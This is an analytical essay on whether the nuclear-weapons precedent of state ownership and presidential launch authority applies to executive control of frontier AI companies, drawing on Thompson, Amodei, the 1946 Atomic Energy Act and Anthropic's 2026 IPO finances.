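# Where the nuclear analogy fails for executive control of advanced AI

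## What the atomic bomb gave American presidents

The United States built the first atomic bombs in secret during the Second World War, in an Army programme called the Manhattan Project, and dropped two of them on Japan in August 1945. A year later Congress put the whole atomic industry under government ownership. Since 1948 official policy has been that only the president can decide to use the weapons. People who expect governments to take charge of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often cite this history as a precedent.

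Whether the precedent holds depends on how firmly the executive, the branch of government that the president heads, can control who may build, hold, sell or use a technology. It also depends on how much the technology lets a president do that no president could do before. Presidents had firm control over the bomb and gained a great deal of new power from it. With AI, they may have one without the other. The systems at issue are frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. A model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run it. Compute is the processing power, supplied mostly by specialised chips, needed to train or run a model.

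### The monopoly of 1946

The Army hoped to keep the bomb after the war and helped draft the first bill on the subject. Congress, and eventually President Harry Truman, rejected the bill for leaving too much power with the military, according to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* on the reference website The President and the Bomb. On 1 August 1946, Truman instead signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission to take over the weapons, factories and research. The president appointed its five members with the Senate's consent.

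The monopoly rested on control of fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Every nuclear weapon needs one or the other, and neither can be mined ready to use. Congress made the Commission the owner of all fissile material in the country and promised to compensate anyone who already held some. Laboratories and hospitals could get some with permission, but never enough for a bomb. The Commission also owned every plant that could make fissile material, except research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Anyone who wanted to transfer or export mined uranium or thorium needed a licence, unless the quantity was trivial. Making an atomic weapon without the Commission's authority became a crime.

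Congress treated knowledge in much the same way. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power. All of it was secret until the Commission decided that publishing it would do no harm. This reversed the ordinary practice, in which an official has to decide that a document is secret. Under the law's wording, a physicist's new idea for a bomb was restricted before any official had seen it. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment if the jury recommended it. Contractors had to keep their staff away from restricted data until the Federal Bureau of Investigation had investigated each person's "character, associations, and loyalty". Congress also revoked existing patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for making fissile material.

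Accounts of this monopoly often leave out the companies that ran its plants. The Commission owned the plants, but Congress expressly allowed it to hire contractors to run them, subject to frequent inspection. General Electric operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State, and Union Carbide the uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress let private firms build and own reactors under construction permits and licences. In 1964 it let them own the nuclear material as well, ending the government's eighteen-year title to all fissile material, but the ban on private bombs has remained in force.

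Congress also kept substantial powers over atomic energy. It set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy with nine senators and nine representatives, no more than five from each house belonging to the same party. The Commission had to keep this committee "fully and currently informed". Every bill on atomic energy went to the committee, which could summon witnesses and documents and hire its own experts. Before the Commission could license any commercial use of atomic energy, a report had to be before Congress for ninety days in session. The president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Separate House and Senate committees have since replaced the Joint Committee, according to the encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Acts*. But for the first three decades of the nuclear age, a small group of legislators with full access watched the programme continuously,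 which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the president alone controlled the bomb.

The statute mostly gave the president himself authority over supply. Each year he decided how much fissile material the Commission should produce and whether it could make bombs. He made the final decision when the armed services appealed against the Commission, and he could order it to deliver weapons to them. Congress wrote nothing about who could order an attack.

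### How the launch decision reached the president

Truman played a smaller part in the attacks of 1945 than most people suppose. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, drafted the strike order, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson approved it on 25 July. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* explains that Truman agreed informally to plans already in motion and signed no order. Groves later called the president's decision "one of noninterference". A wartime agreement also required the United States and Britain to get each other's consent before using the bomb on anyone else.

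The rule that only the president can authorize a nuclear strike dates from 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki. That day Groves reported that another bomb would be ready in about a week, and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, wrote back that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet the same day that he had stopped the atomic bombing because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

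For three years after that, Truman controlled the bombs because the services could not drop what the Commission held. Possession mattered all the more because early weapons had no locks. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a history of launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists, points out that whoever had one could set it off. Truman told Defense Secretary James Forrestal in July 1948 that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one.

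Forrestal pressed Truman for custody of the whole stockpile anyway. He came to the White House with the service secretaries on 21 July 1948, while the Soviet Union was blockading Berlin. Wellerstein (2025), in an extract from his book *The Most Awful Responsibility*, reconstructs the meeting from the diary of David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman. Forrestal made serious military arguments. He said that split control could cause fatal confusion in a surprise attack, that crews needed to handle the weapons they would have to use, and that the services could spread the bombs around in advance and help improve their design. Truman answered that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" but a means of wiping out women, children and unarmed people. He refused the request within two days.

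The formal rule came from a separate inquiry. That May, Army Secretary Kenneth Royall had asked the National Security Council who had the authority to order atomic attacks, and had suggested that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services, might do so on their own initiative. The State Department replied that the question had never officially come before it. In September the Council answered in a paper, NSC-30, that the decision belonged to the president, "when he considers such decision to be required". Wellerstein calls NSC-30 the first official document to enshrine sole launch authority, the rule that only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons.

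On 30 November 1950, during the Korean War, the White House stated that "by law" only the president could authorise use of the bomb. The President and the Bomb calls this incorrect, since no statute covered the point. Knight-Boyle misdates the statement to November 1946, which makes it look like a reading of the Atomic Energy Act, passed a few months earlier. The administration was actually trying to calm a scare over its own remarks about Korea.

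Since the rule was only a directive, later presidents could bend it. Truman never let the military hold more than nine complete weapons. By the time Dwight Eisenhower left office in January 1961, the services held about 90 per cent of more than 18,000 weapons. Eisenhower also authorised some uses of nuclear weapons in advance, a practice known as predelegation. In April 1956 he let air defence forces use them against bombers attacking the United States. Instructions that he approved in 1959 allowed certain commanders to answer a major attack with nuclear weapons if they could not reach him in time. John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that a subordinate could now begin a thermonuclear war on his own initiative. Standing orders also required commanders to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared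 during an attack. Lyndon Johnson had those orders revised in 1968, and the last formal predelegation appears to have ended in 1992.

The justification for giving the president sole control of nuclear weapons changed from restraint to speed. Truman wanted one person to decide so that nobody would use the bomb rashly, and he made that choice when no other country had one. By the later Cold War, the argument was that a president might have only minutes to respond to incoming missiles. That remains the main defence of the rule today. No law requires a president to consult anyone before ordering a strike. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, now describes the authority as inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief, an argument that came some time after the practice it supports.

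### Did the bomb remake the presidency?

Launch authority is a terrible but narrow power, and the larger claim is that it spread into the rest of government. The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. argued in *The Imperial Presidency* (1973) that foreign crises had led presidents to take over powers the Constitution gave to Congress, above all the power to go to war. The historian Garry Wills attributed the change more narrowly to the atomic bomb in his book *Bomb Power*. He summarized the argument in a Carnegie Council talk introduced by Joanne Myers, published as a transcript under the same title (Wills and Myers, 2010).

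Wills observes that American wars usually suspend part of the Constitution until peace restores it. This did not happen after 1945, because the Cold War was a new emergency and the bomb was a secret to guard. The Manhattan Project became the model. Groves had spent vast sums that Congress never knowingly approved, and had answered to almost nobody. Once the president alone could order a nuclear strike, Wills argues, other powers followed from the need to protect and deliver the weapon. Bombers, and later submarines and missiles, had to be ready at all hours, which required bases, radar stations and friendly governments abroad. According to Bookforum, Wills writes that the nuclear production complex used 6.2 per cent of the country's electricity by the mid-1950s.

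Secrecy also helped presidents politically, because it let their officials dismiss critics who lacked clearance. Wills recounts that Admiral William Crowe, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, advised the Senate before the 1991 Gulf War to give sanctions more time. Secretary of State James Baker then called Crowe's opinion worthless because he no longer had clearance to read the cables. Citizens and most legislators can always be dismissed on the same grounds. Powers (2010), in a sympathetic essay for the New York Review of Books, considers control of information the most significant of the powers that Wills traces to the bomb. He also quotes Vice President Dick Cheney, who said in 2008 that a president who wished to launch "doesn't have to check with anybody".

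Part of this case rests on a misreading of the 1946 Act. Wills, as the historian Paul Boyer reports in The American Scholar's *The Imbalance of Power*, holds that the Act gave the power to order a nuclear attack solely to the president and so "irrevocably altered" the office. The nearest provision is section 6, which lets the president direct the Commission to hand weapons over to the services for whatever use he "deems necessary in the interest of national defense". It covers who holds the weapons and for what purpose, but it does not require the president's approval for each attack or bar someone else from giving the order. Royall's question of May 1948 is good evidence that officials at the time did not think Congress had settled the matter, since an Army secretary would hardly have suggested the Joint Chiefs as an alternative if the law had named the president 21 months before. Wills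 is closer to the truth about the Act's effect, because custody did give Truman control in practice. But he also attributes sole authority to the lack of time to consult anyone during a Soviet attack, which does not explain why Truman had claimed the decision four years before the Soviet Union tested a bomb.

Reviewers mostly accepted Wills's catalogue of abuses but doubted that the bomb explained them all. *Arming the president*, in The Christian Century, noted that the Pentagon was finished in 1943, two years before Hiroshima, and traced the national security state to a much broader idea of American security that took hold in the early 1940s. It found no evidence for Wills's claim that Truman bypassed Congress over Korea to protect his freedom to use the bomb later. Perkovich (2010), in *Book Review*, asked whether the memory of Pearl Harbor and the contest with the Soviet Union would have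 centralised power without the bomb, and whether secrecy and covert action would stop if every warhead vanished. Neither question can be tested. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein, in *Jeremy Bernstein on Garry Wills' 'Bomb Power'*, listed factual errors in the first 26 pages but agreed that the government had built the bomb unconstitutionally. He called the attempt to tie all later abuses to it "procrustean", meaning that Wills had forced the facts to fit. He also compared the bomb with wartime radar, which was highly secret too but was developed within ordinary budgets. Secrecy alone therefore cannot explain how Groves escaped congressional oversight.

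Boyer raised the most important objection for everyday government, which is that much of the executive's growth came through regulatory agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. These agencies deal with ordinary people and firms. The bomb gave presidents a power over war that they did not have to share, and it helped make clearances and constant military readiness a normal part of peacetime, but it helped them very little in running the rest of the government.

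### Five features of the nuclear case

Five features of this history carried most of the weight, and each can be compared with AI separately.

1. State ownership. The government owned the weapons and, at first, all the fissile material and the plants that made it, even where a company ran the plant.
2. A scarce material. Without highly enriched uranium or plutonium there is no bomb, so officials could control the weapon by controlling a substance.
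3. Secrecy. The law restricted knowledge of the weapon by default, and a clearance system decided who could take part in arguments about it.
4. Use only in war. The United States has used the bomb twice, both times in August 1945. A president can threaten with it in peacetime but cannot administer anything with it, and the peacetime effects that Wills describes came from the apparatus around the weapon.
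5. One person's decision. A single official can order its use, under a rule that presidents made by directive and that Congress never wrote into law.

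## The argument that governments will control AI as they controlled the bomb

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, published the essay *Anthropic and Alignment* at the start of March 2026, just after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of its Claude models. Thompson thought Anthropic should have expected the break, because any government would turn on a private firm that held something like an atomic bomb and tried to set conditions on it.

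Thompson took the comparison from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) reports that in an interview at Davos on 20 January, Amodei called it "crazy" to let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China and said it was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". He ended the sentence with the seller bragging that Boeing had made the casings, according to TechRadar's *I think it's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea*. The remark was loose, and M.G. Siegler's *AI Am Become Death* points out that it makes the chips the weapon, while AI is only what the chips produce, and that North Korea already has the bomb. Amodei was also talking about a foreign rival, whereas Thompson applied the comparison to a company and its own government.

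### Thompson's premises

Thompson's essay, quoted by the blogger John Gruber (2026), starts from the view that international law rests on power. Some capabilities limit what even the United States can do, which is why it can bomb Iran but not North Korea. To the extent that AI is on the level of nuclear weapons, a company that builds it is assembling "a power base that potentially rivals the U.S. military". Thompson argues that the government would have every incentive to destroy a private bomb-maker that dictated terms to its armed forces. He concludes that Anthropic must accept a subservient position and leave decisions about use to Congress and the president, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

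The argument depends on how powerful AI becomes. Thompson grants that current models do not rival the US military, and he relies on Amodei's forecast that later models might. Amodei has argued for that forecast as prominently as anyone, so the argument is especially awkward for him. Readers who doubt the forecast can accept every other step and still reject the conclusion.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that the best analogy for AI "at least at the current stage" is to cars, aircraft or drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if they are badly designed. He also wrote that the strongest systems may one day look "more like weaponizable nuclear materials". *Anthropic Armageddon*, a hostile column in the Washington Examiner, quotes that line as scaremongering. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*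 says he already puts AI in the same category as nuclear weapons, which overlooks his distinction between current and future systems. For the current stage, he asked for binding regulation. Governments regulate aircraft and medicines through agencies that work under statutes, and they leave the factories in private hands.

### Prediction, law and morality

Thompson's case against Anthropic depends on the word "intolerable", which can express a prediction or a judgement. His site's weekly round-up, Stratechery's *Higher Powers and Lower Macs*, describes the company's concerns as legitimate and its position as intolerable. Nilay Patel, the editor of The Verge, read the essay as "a full-throated case for fascism". On the talk show TBPN, Thompson replied that it was "not a normative article" and that he had meant intolerable to those with power. On that account he was only predicting how states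 behave, and it would take separate arguments to show that such behaviour is legal or desirable.

The essay's prediction has held up moderately well. The next day, Thompson (2026), in *Technological Scale and Government Control, Paramount/Netflix/Warner Bros*, acknowledged a large difference from 1945. The government paid for the bomb from the start, whereas private companies developed AI for civilian markets and the government is one customer among many. He still expected the government to demand control, and to use coercion if its purchases gave it too little leverage. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). The government was deciding who could use a private product, much as Thompson would expect.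 But Amodei still ran the company, and the order was much milder than destroying the firm.

Thompson also has trouble explaining the timing. By his own account, AI was not yet comparable to the bomb, so fear of a rival power cannot fully explain what the Pentagon did. He could answer that a government has to act before a firm grows too strong to coerce, but then the Pentagon should have been just as wary of OpenAI. Siegler notes that it quickly signed a contract with OpenAI instead. He suspects that the administration and Anthropic's leaders simply dislike each other.

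The nuclear precedent is evidence against the idea that a president can legally take control of AI on his own, because the state monopoly on the bomb came from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. An anonymous commenter on Hacker News objected to Thompson that Congress wrote the nuclear laws and that he treats the wishes of the executive as the will of the United States. A forum comment has no authority, but the history supports it on who may build and own the weapon. Only control over the decision to launch came from the president's own directive. Siegler adds that it is illegal for a private company to make nuclear weapons but not to work on AI. Even Gruber, who largely sides with Thompson, complains that Congress has been absent from the affair.

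Thompson, too, wants Congress to act. He told TBPN that he wanted it to pass a law on digital surveillance and wanted Anthropic to sell to the government. If "legal or not legal" is not the standard, he reasoned, then an unelected executive ends up deciding which uses are acceptable. That reasoning is sound when the government has no other supplier, but one firm's refusal decides very little when there are several. Dean Ball, a policy writer quoted in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, concedes that the military probably should not accept policy limits from a contractor. He thinks the rational response was to cancel the contract and say why. In his view, by threatening the company's wider business, the Pentagon told every firm in America that its property is safe only until the government wants it.

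That leaves the question of who should decide. Gruber sees Thompson's essay as a case against "corporatocracy", in which the heads of defence contractors would set policy in place of elected leaders. Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, argues from the state's monopoly on force. Americans may own a gun but not a working tank or a nuclear bomb, because a state that private forces can defeat can no longer make laws. If AI companies are right about what they are building, he says, whoever controls it will effectively rule, so the companies must submit to the state. Smith adds that the public may own cars, which can kill crowds, because banning them would wreck the economy. He thinks AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, may still belong under weapons rules. Such rules would apply to every developer and user, which is very different from giving a president power over one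 firm.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published a sharper version of the case in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, in which a company called McBombalds owns the atomic bomb. The company sells the government a version that disarms itself over population centres, but keeps its own arsenal, where it can switch that safeguard off. The writer admits that the right response is not obvious. The story is effective because it assumes the disputed point, that the product is a bomb. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, and much of what they buy is help with writing software.

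The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) makes that objection in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. He traces the private-bomb argument to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who asked in 2024 whether anyone would let Uber improvise atomic bombs. Patel agrees that companies are poor stewards of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, but thinks the Pentagon is no better because nobody is qualified. He thinks AI is more like industrialisation, which had thousands of uses, than like one self-contained weapon. He accepts the need for some regulation but does not know how to design it so that nobody could use it to take over. Another podcast host, Robert Wiblin, says that people who back elected government but worry about what a particular government would do are not hypocrites, because they are weighing the process against the likely outcome.

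Thompson has good reason to say that an elected government has a better claim than a company's chief executive to direct the armed forces. But it does not follow that the president alone should direct AI companies. Thompson himself says that Congress, as well as the president, should decide.

### What scholars have learned from the comparison

Thompson told TBPN that governments can track and intercept fissile material, but that weights and software are much harder to deal with. Researchers have argued over such differences for years. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. She ran keyword searches in academic databases, a preprint archive and the open web, screened the results, and followed up reference lists. She included works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew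 explicitly on the nuclear case. She excluded those that engaged too thinly with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing treaties to particular uses of AI.

Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas:

1. The early years of a transformative technology. These studies go back to the period around 1945, when scientists and officials first tried to control the bomb.
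2. International security and strategy. One proposal adapts the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. States would deter each other from a dash for superintelligence by threatening to disable each other's AI facilities.
3. International institutions and agreements. Many of these works discuss a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world.
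4. Domestic safety regulation. The models here include nuclear power regulators, who require operators to show in advance that risks stay below a set threshold.

Hatz argues that researchers can learn from nuclear history even if AI is very unlike nuclear technology, which is the critics' usual objection. They can borrow its vocabulary of deterrence and stability, study its failures, and cite its most ambitious plans to get ambitious plans considered now. The differences can also be instructive. Scholars who asked whether an "IAEA for AI" would work found that inspectors could not monitor fast-changing software as they monitor uranium, and several concluded that governments should monitor the hardware instead. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have taken over all dangerous nuclear activity. One study in the review concludes that the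 Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as a way to lock in the American lead, and infers that rivals will consider an AI agreement unfair if it does the same. In another, the philosopher Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project. He warns against leaving safety work until just before powerful AI arrives, because secrecy would not hold rivals back for long.

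Her method favours this conclusion to some extent. She included only works that draw recommendations from nuclear history, so writers who think that history useless were unlikely to appear in her sample. None of her four areas concerns which branch of government ends up in charge.

In *AI and the A-bomb*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept that both technologies need scarce physical inputs, which for AI are chips. They think the important similarities end there. Companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments built two. They also argue that AI has nothing like the line between a power station and a bomb programme, because a system that helps a chemist find a drug could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. The nuclear line is blurrier than they allow, since centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich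 it for bombs, but it exists and inspectors can look for it. Klyman and Piliero recommend norms of conduct over trying to lock the technology down, such as a joint American and Chinese pledge to limit AI in influence operations, modelled on the 2015 promise by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal intellectual property by hacking.

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published by AI Frontiers, object to using the non-proliferation system as a model. They describe it as an export cartel, which works only if its members hold something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere, and they deny that AI has any such input. They also argue that the value of nuclear weapons is binary, since even a crude old bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually as systems improve, like that of aircraft carriers or electricity.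 If they are right, no single model will suddenly give a company the immunity that North Korea got from its bomb, which is a serious problem for Thompson's argument. They allow that superintelligence might change this by giving its creator a lasting lead, so their disagreement with him is about how likely that is.

Hatz is closer to Klyman and Piliero than their verdicts suggest. They too draw on the Cold War. By their account, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a warhead, and they would like rivals to share AI safety technology in the same way. Horowitz and Kahn are harder to reconcile with her, because they think work on an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from better models such as the Food and Drug Administration. Hatz replies only that policymakers already use the analogy, so scholars should keep examining it. That is a good reason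 to test the comparison, but it doesn't support copying nuclear policy.

### Control and power

Most of this debate concerns control of the technology, but the nuclear precedent also includes the new powers that the bomb gave presidents. Those powers depended on control of the bomb. Thompson assumes a similar link when he predicts that governments will seize on AI because it is a source of power.

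But his own worry about surveillance shows that the two do not always go together. He told TBPN that surveillance laws are based on the assumption that somebody has to go to a place and tap a telephone line, and that this effort used to limit what the government could do. Computers removed much of that limit without any change in the law, and he expects AI to go much further, for example by sifting the data that agencies buy from commercial sellers. AI can do this because, unlike the bomb, it is a general product that companies sell to all comers. A president has less control over a product sold this widely, since he does not choose the customers and a firm may turn him down. But if one firm refuses to help an agency search millions of people's records, the agency can try another.

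## Private ownership and commercial incentive

An agency can buy AI from other suppliers on the open market, but those suppliers can also sell to other customers. The companies that ran the plutonium and uranium plants did not have that option, because the government was the only lawful customer for what they made.

### Why a single customer had such a hold

A sole buyer is in a strong position because the seller has no one else to sell to if they disagree. A nuclear contractor that rejected the Atomic Energy Commission's terms had no other buyer, no plant of its own and no right to take its secret methods to a civilian rival. When the chemical company DuPont gave up Hanford in 1946, General Electric took over the reactors. DuPont was free to leave, and so was General Electric, which also sold lamps and turbines, but no firm could stay in the nuclear business on its own terms.

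Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 and keep both its models and a fast-growing list of buyers. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 twelve months earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. They included more than half of the Fortune 500.

### The federal share

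In July 2025 the Pentagon made AI awards worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The table compares Anthropic's $200 million ceiling with its revenue in successive periods. The figures come from the company's prospectus, as Financial Express reports them, and from a later update in Moran (2026), *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | $200 million as a share |
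|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $386 million | 52% |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 4.4% |
| January to June 2026 | $16.29 billion | 1.2% |
| January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | 0.6% |

When the Pentagon made the award, it was worth more than half of Anthropic's revenue for its last full year. A little over a year later, the awards to all four firms together equalled only 2.4 per cent of Anthropic's revenue for nine months.

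The table overstates the award's value in any one period, since $200 million was the most the Pentagon could pay over the life of the agreement. It also omits Anthropic's other federal work. In their prospectus letter, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026), the founders say the company works with federal, state and allied governments on matters from child services to intelligence collection. Federal sales would have to reach about $1.7 billion, eight times the award, to make up even 5 per cent of the nine-month total. That is unlikely in a year when President Trump told agencies to stop using the company's products.

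US securities rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus but allow unaudited figures for part of a year, so the 2026 numbers are best treated as unaudited. The "run-rate" figures common in the press are weaker still, because they only scale up a recent stretch of sales to a full year, as Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* explains. The newsletter also suggests that Anthropic counts some sales through cloud companies at their full price, while its peers count only the net amount. Sales through cloud providers made up 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue from January to September, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. Even if all those sales were excluded, the Pentagon's $200 million would be only about 1.2 per cent of the remaining revenue.

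The award's share of OpenAI's revenue is harder to work out, because the company is not publicly listed and most of the available figures come from leaks and company statements. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's internal documents project a $14 billion loss for 2026. The Pentagon's $200 million would cover about five days of that loss. It would reach 1 per cent of OpenAI's revenue only if sales were as low as $20 billion a year, less than a third of Anthropic's recent pace. That seems unlikely, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter. The award was a larger share of revenue for xAI, which took in $3.2 billion in 2025.

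Federal purchases are only a small part of the government's leverage, however. According to MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*, Anthropic says that retaliation could cost it billions of dollars. That is many times what the Pentagon had agreed to spend, so most of the loss would have to come from other buyers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warns in its prospectus that customers may delay or drop purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts, because of the dispute. Officials can also threaten to compel a sale by law, as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did in February when he raised the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing private industry.

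### How commercial incentives affect the government's grip

Anthropic charges most customers by how much they use its models, so wide release brings in more money. Wide release also weakens the executive's control, because the product spreads through the economy before officials have decided what to do about it. In a Zapier poll of 500 US executives, cited by ITPro, 47 per cent said their company would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off its service the next day. Zapier sells automation software and the respondents may have exaggerated, but a president who shut down such a supplier would certainly face objections from its customers.

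The June order against foreign users also cut off Americans, because Anthropic could comply in time only by switching the models off for everyone, according to a technology executive quoted by ITPro. Future models are the most exposed to such orders. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) points out that a frontier model loses its value within months, when a newer one appears. A government that delays a launch by a few weeks therefore takes away a good part of the time the model has to earn money. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model.

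Foreign customers make a firm easier to pressure, because Washington can cut off their access by export order. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic lists the possible return of such controls among its risks. But if the government uses this power often, it may lose some control of the technology. Foreign buyers who cannot rely on an American model have a reason to choose one made in their own country, where American officials have much less say.

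Anthropic has raised so much money from investors that it does not need a $200 million contract. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering of 980 million shares at $83 each raised $81.3 billion. Mowshowitz calculates that it already had about $131 billion on hand when it filed the prospectus in October. Amodei promised on the day of the listing not to bend to "either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

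Anthropic's agreements for computing power, chips and data centres could cost up to $807 billion over the coming decade, according to a New York Times tally cited in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Some of that is conditional and may never fall due, but computing already took 55 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2026. The agreement with SpaceXAI alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic can easily do without the Pentagon's money, but an order that froze its commercial sales for several months would seriously threaten the company.

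A hostile remark from the president can also move a public company's share price. Stanciuc reports that the prospectus warns of investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts. But shareholders who wanted Amodei to make peace with the White House could do little to force him. The seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters through a single special share, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects most of the directors. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the offering set aside up to 20 per cent of its shares for small investors, so a president who ruined the company would hurt many ordinary savers. On balance, the listing probably reduces the executive's leverage.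 A firm still preparing to list is easier to pressure, because a hostile order at the wrong moment could delay the sale or cut its price. OpenAI may be in that position for some time, since Asianet Newsable does not expect it to list before 2027 (*Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*).

Competition for staff weakens government control further, because a government that took over an AI company could not make its researchers stay. Nuclear scientists could resign too, but no private American firm could lawfully hire them to build bombs. An AI researcher can do the same work for a rival the following month, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic names the loss of key staff as a risk, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The government has leverage over employees who need visas, however, and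 Stanciuc reports that Anthropic also warns of unfavourable visa decisions.

### Proposals to change who owns the companies

On 2 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. Lichtenberg describes it as a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the largest AI firms, payable in shares. A public fund would hold and vote the shares, sit on company boards and pay dividends to Americans. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that Sanders wrote the government could then block decisions that might harm the public.

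Half of Anthropic would be worth about $1 trillion at its value on the first day of trading. But unless Congress overrode the founders' special share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, a fund with half of the ordinary voting shares would have only about a quarter of those votes. The president's power under the bill would depend on who instructed the fund's managers. If he could dismiss them at will, he would gain a say in running the companies, but he would gain much less if Congress protected the managers as it protected the atomic energy commissioners in 1946.

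Trump prefers a voluntary version. On 5 June he told reporters that "pieces" of the companies might go to the American public, and he spoke of a partnership. Ma cites a report by the news site NOTUS that officials had held preliminary talks with executives about firms handing over shares, with the returns perhaps going to households. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had first pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025. The Trump administration already holds stakes in about 20 private companies, including the chipmaker Intel, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

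Neither plan had changed Anthropic's ownership by the time the company listed. Its prospectus describes separate classes of shares for ordinary investors, business partners, employees, the founders and the trust, but none for the government. A deal with OpenAI seems more likely, since its chief executive suggested one.

David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, opposed both ideas in June. He argued that a government that owned AI could put Americans under mass surveillance, enforce ideological conformity and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. He is right that ownership would remove a private firm's power to refuse. But an agency could do most of what he fears without ownership if it had a willing supplier. Trump endorsed the idea of public stakes hours after Sacks objected.

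The security writer Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders went further in August, proposing that the government take over both OpenAI and Anthropic if stock market investors rejected them. Congress would oversee the companies' research as it oversees the national laboratories, and public utilities would run the computing. They note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI labs.

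Schneier and Sanders's plan is the closest to what Congress did in 1946. Congress could promise to compensate owners of fissile material at little cost then, because private owners had so little of it. Buying Anthropic in November 2026 would have cost about $2 trillion, ten times the $200 billion research portfolio that Schneier and Sanders say Congress manages. Waiting for a collapse, as they propose, would make the purchase affordable. They would also put salaries on the civil service scale and let unhappy employees leave, which is hard to reconcile with their view that the companies' value lies in their talented scientists and engineers. And if free models are only months behind, as they say, owning two firms would give the government little control over the technology.

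The condition they set was far from met in late 2026, at least for Anthropic. Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as it offered. It had also made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. OpenAI had not yet been tested.

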